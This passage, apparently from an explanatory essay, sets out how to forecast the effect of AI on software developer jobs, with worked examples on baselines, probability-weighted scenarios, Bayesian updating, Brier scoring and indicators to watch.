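Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* separates capability from adoption. One of its tests is whether AI could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, setting aside regulation and whether there is enough computing power to automate them all at once. Regulation or a shortage of computing power could delay adoption for years after the capability exists.

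### Jobs grew and jobs were lost

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 people and has been growing by 5% a year. After AI arrives, it grows by 2% a year. Ten years later it has 100,000 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 121,900 people, 22% more than at the start. On the old trend it would have had 100,000 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 162,900, so it is 25% smaller than that trend implied. A newspaper could truthfully report that 21,900 jobs were created or that 41,000 were lost, depending on whether it compared the total with the starting number or the old trend.

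The second report depends on the baseline, the growth that the forecaster thinks would have happened without AI.

| Growth without AI | People after ten years without AI | Actual total of 121,900, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 162,900 | 25% smaller |
| 3% a year | 134,400 | 9% smaller |
| 1% a year | 110,500 | 10% larger |

The years just before ChatGPT make a poor baseline because they include the pandemic hiring boom, which no one would expect to last a decade. The bureau's projection is no better as a baseline without AI, because it already adjusts for AI, and subtracting a further AI effect would count part of that effect twice. Growth among other staff in the same industries, which Crane and Soto used, is probably the best choice, though it can also be wrong if AI changes how fast those industries grow.

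### What an average hides

The forecaster can now assign probabilities to several possible paths. In this example, the chance of whole-job automation is the 10% worked out above, and the other probabilities are again only illustrative.

| Path | Yearly change | People in 2036 for every 100 now | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for software keeps pace with AI | +5% | 163 | 20% |
| Growth slows | +2% | 122 | 55% |
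| The occupation slowly shrinks | −2% | 82 | 15% |
| Whole-job automation spreads | A sudden collapse | 20 | 10% |

Reporting only the forecast's average of 114, or 14% growth in the number of developers, would be misleading, because none of the four paths leads to 114 and in one of them four in five jobs disappear.

Without the path to whole-job automation, the average would be 124. Adding a 10% chance of collapse lowers the average forecast from 24% growth to 14% growth, which few readers would recognise as a warning. Even with a 20% chance of collapse, the average forecast would be growth of about 3%.

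The same table gives different probabilities depending on what it means for AI to take programmers' jobs. There is a 10% chance that AI replaces programmers, a 25% chance that there are fewer of them than today, and an 80% chance that there are fewer than the old 5% trend would have produced. An employer planning next year's hiring can mostly ignore the 10%, but it matters to the student, who may work for 40 years and might reasonably choose a course that would also be useful outside software.

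### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster who writes down in advance what would change her mind is less likely to explain away contrary evidence later. Redwood Research does this in its post on Anthropic's prediction that extremely capable AI will arrive by early 2027. It proposes calling the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of a short list of things, including remote white-collar work, by the start of July 2027.

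She can also decide how much each piece of evidence should change her forecast. Suppose she puts the chance of whole-job automation at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks that several large firms running important software for two years with no developers would be three times as likely if automation were on its way as if it were not. If she sees this happen, her odds become 3 to 9, and her probability rises to 25%.

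Nobody will know until 2036 whether a ten-year forecast was right, so she should add some predictions that can be checked sooner. One could be that the bureau's 2027 projection for developers will fall below 10.2%. She can score each prediction by squaring the difference between her probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% prediction scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it comes true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One score means little, but after 20 or 30 she will know whether her average is better than that.

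### What to watch

| Sign | Suggests that AI is replacing the job | Suggests a productivity tool |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled human hours per release, including later repairs | They keep falling, and more releases need none | They level off as review and repairs take over |
| Teams with no developer | Their software survives outages and outside changes for years | They keep calling in a freelancer |
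| Changes that no person reviews | They increase, and serious faults don't | A few costly faults bring the reviewers back |
| Hiring of beginners | It stays low after business recovers | It recovers along with business |
| Insurance for software that nobody has read | Insurers sell it at ordinary prices | Insurers insist on an engineer's approval |

Skilled hours per release are the most direct sign, but hardly anyone publishes them. The shop's refund feature needs 30 skilled hours. If that number fell by a fifth every year, it would reach one hour in about 15 years. If it halved every year, it would take about five. A steady percentage fall never reaches zero, so a forecaster should also track the share of releases that needed no skilled hours. That share could stay at zero for years while average skilled hours fall steeply.

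Teams with no developer are easy to miscount because their failures often go unreported. A shop owner whose home-made app stops working may just go back to the telephone. To count these teams accurately, a researcher would have to sign up a few hundred when they start, then ask every few months whether the software still works, whether anyone with software skills has helped, and what happened when something outside the program changed. The kind of software matters too, so three banks with no developer would be stronger evidence of replacement than a thousand shops.

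Public records are easier to follow but less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 one employer, the coffee company Nespresso, had finally ticked New York's box for layoffs involving new technology. It laid off 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the state's notices over the period. A jump in that number would be worth noticing, but you can't conclude much from a low one, because the notices leave out jobs that companies don't refill.
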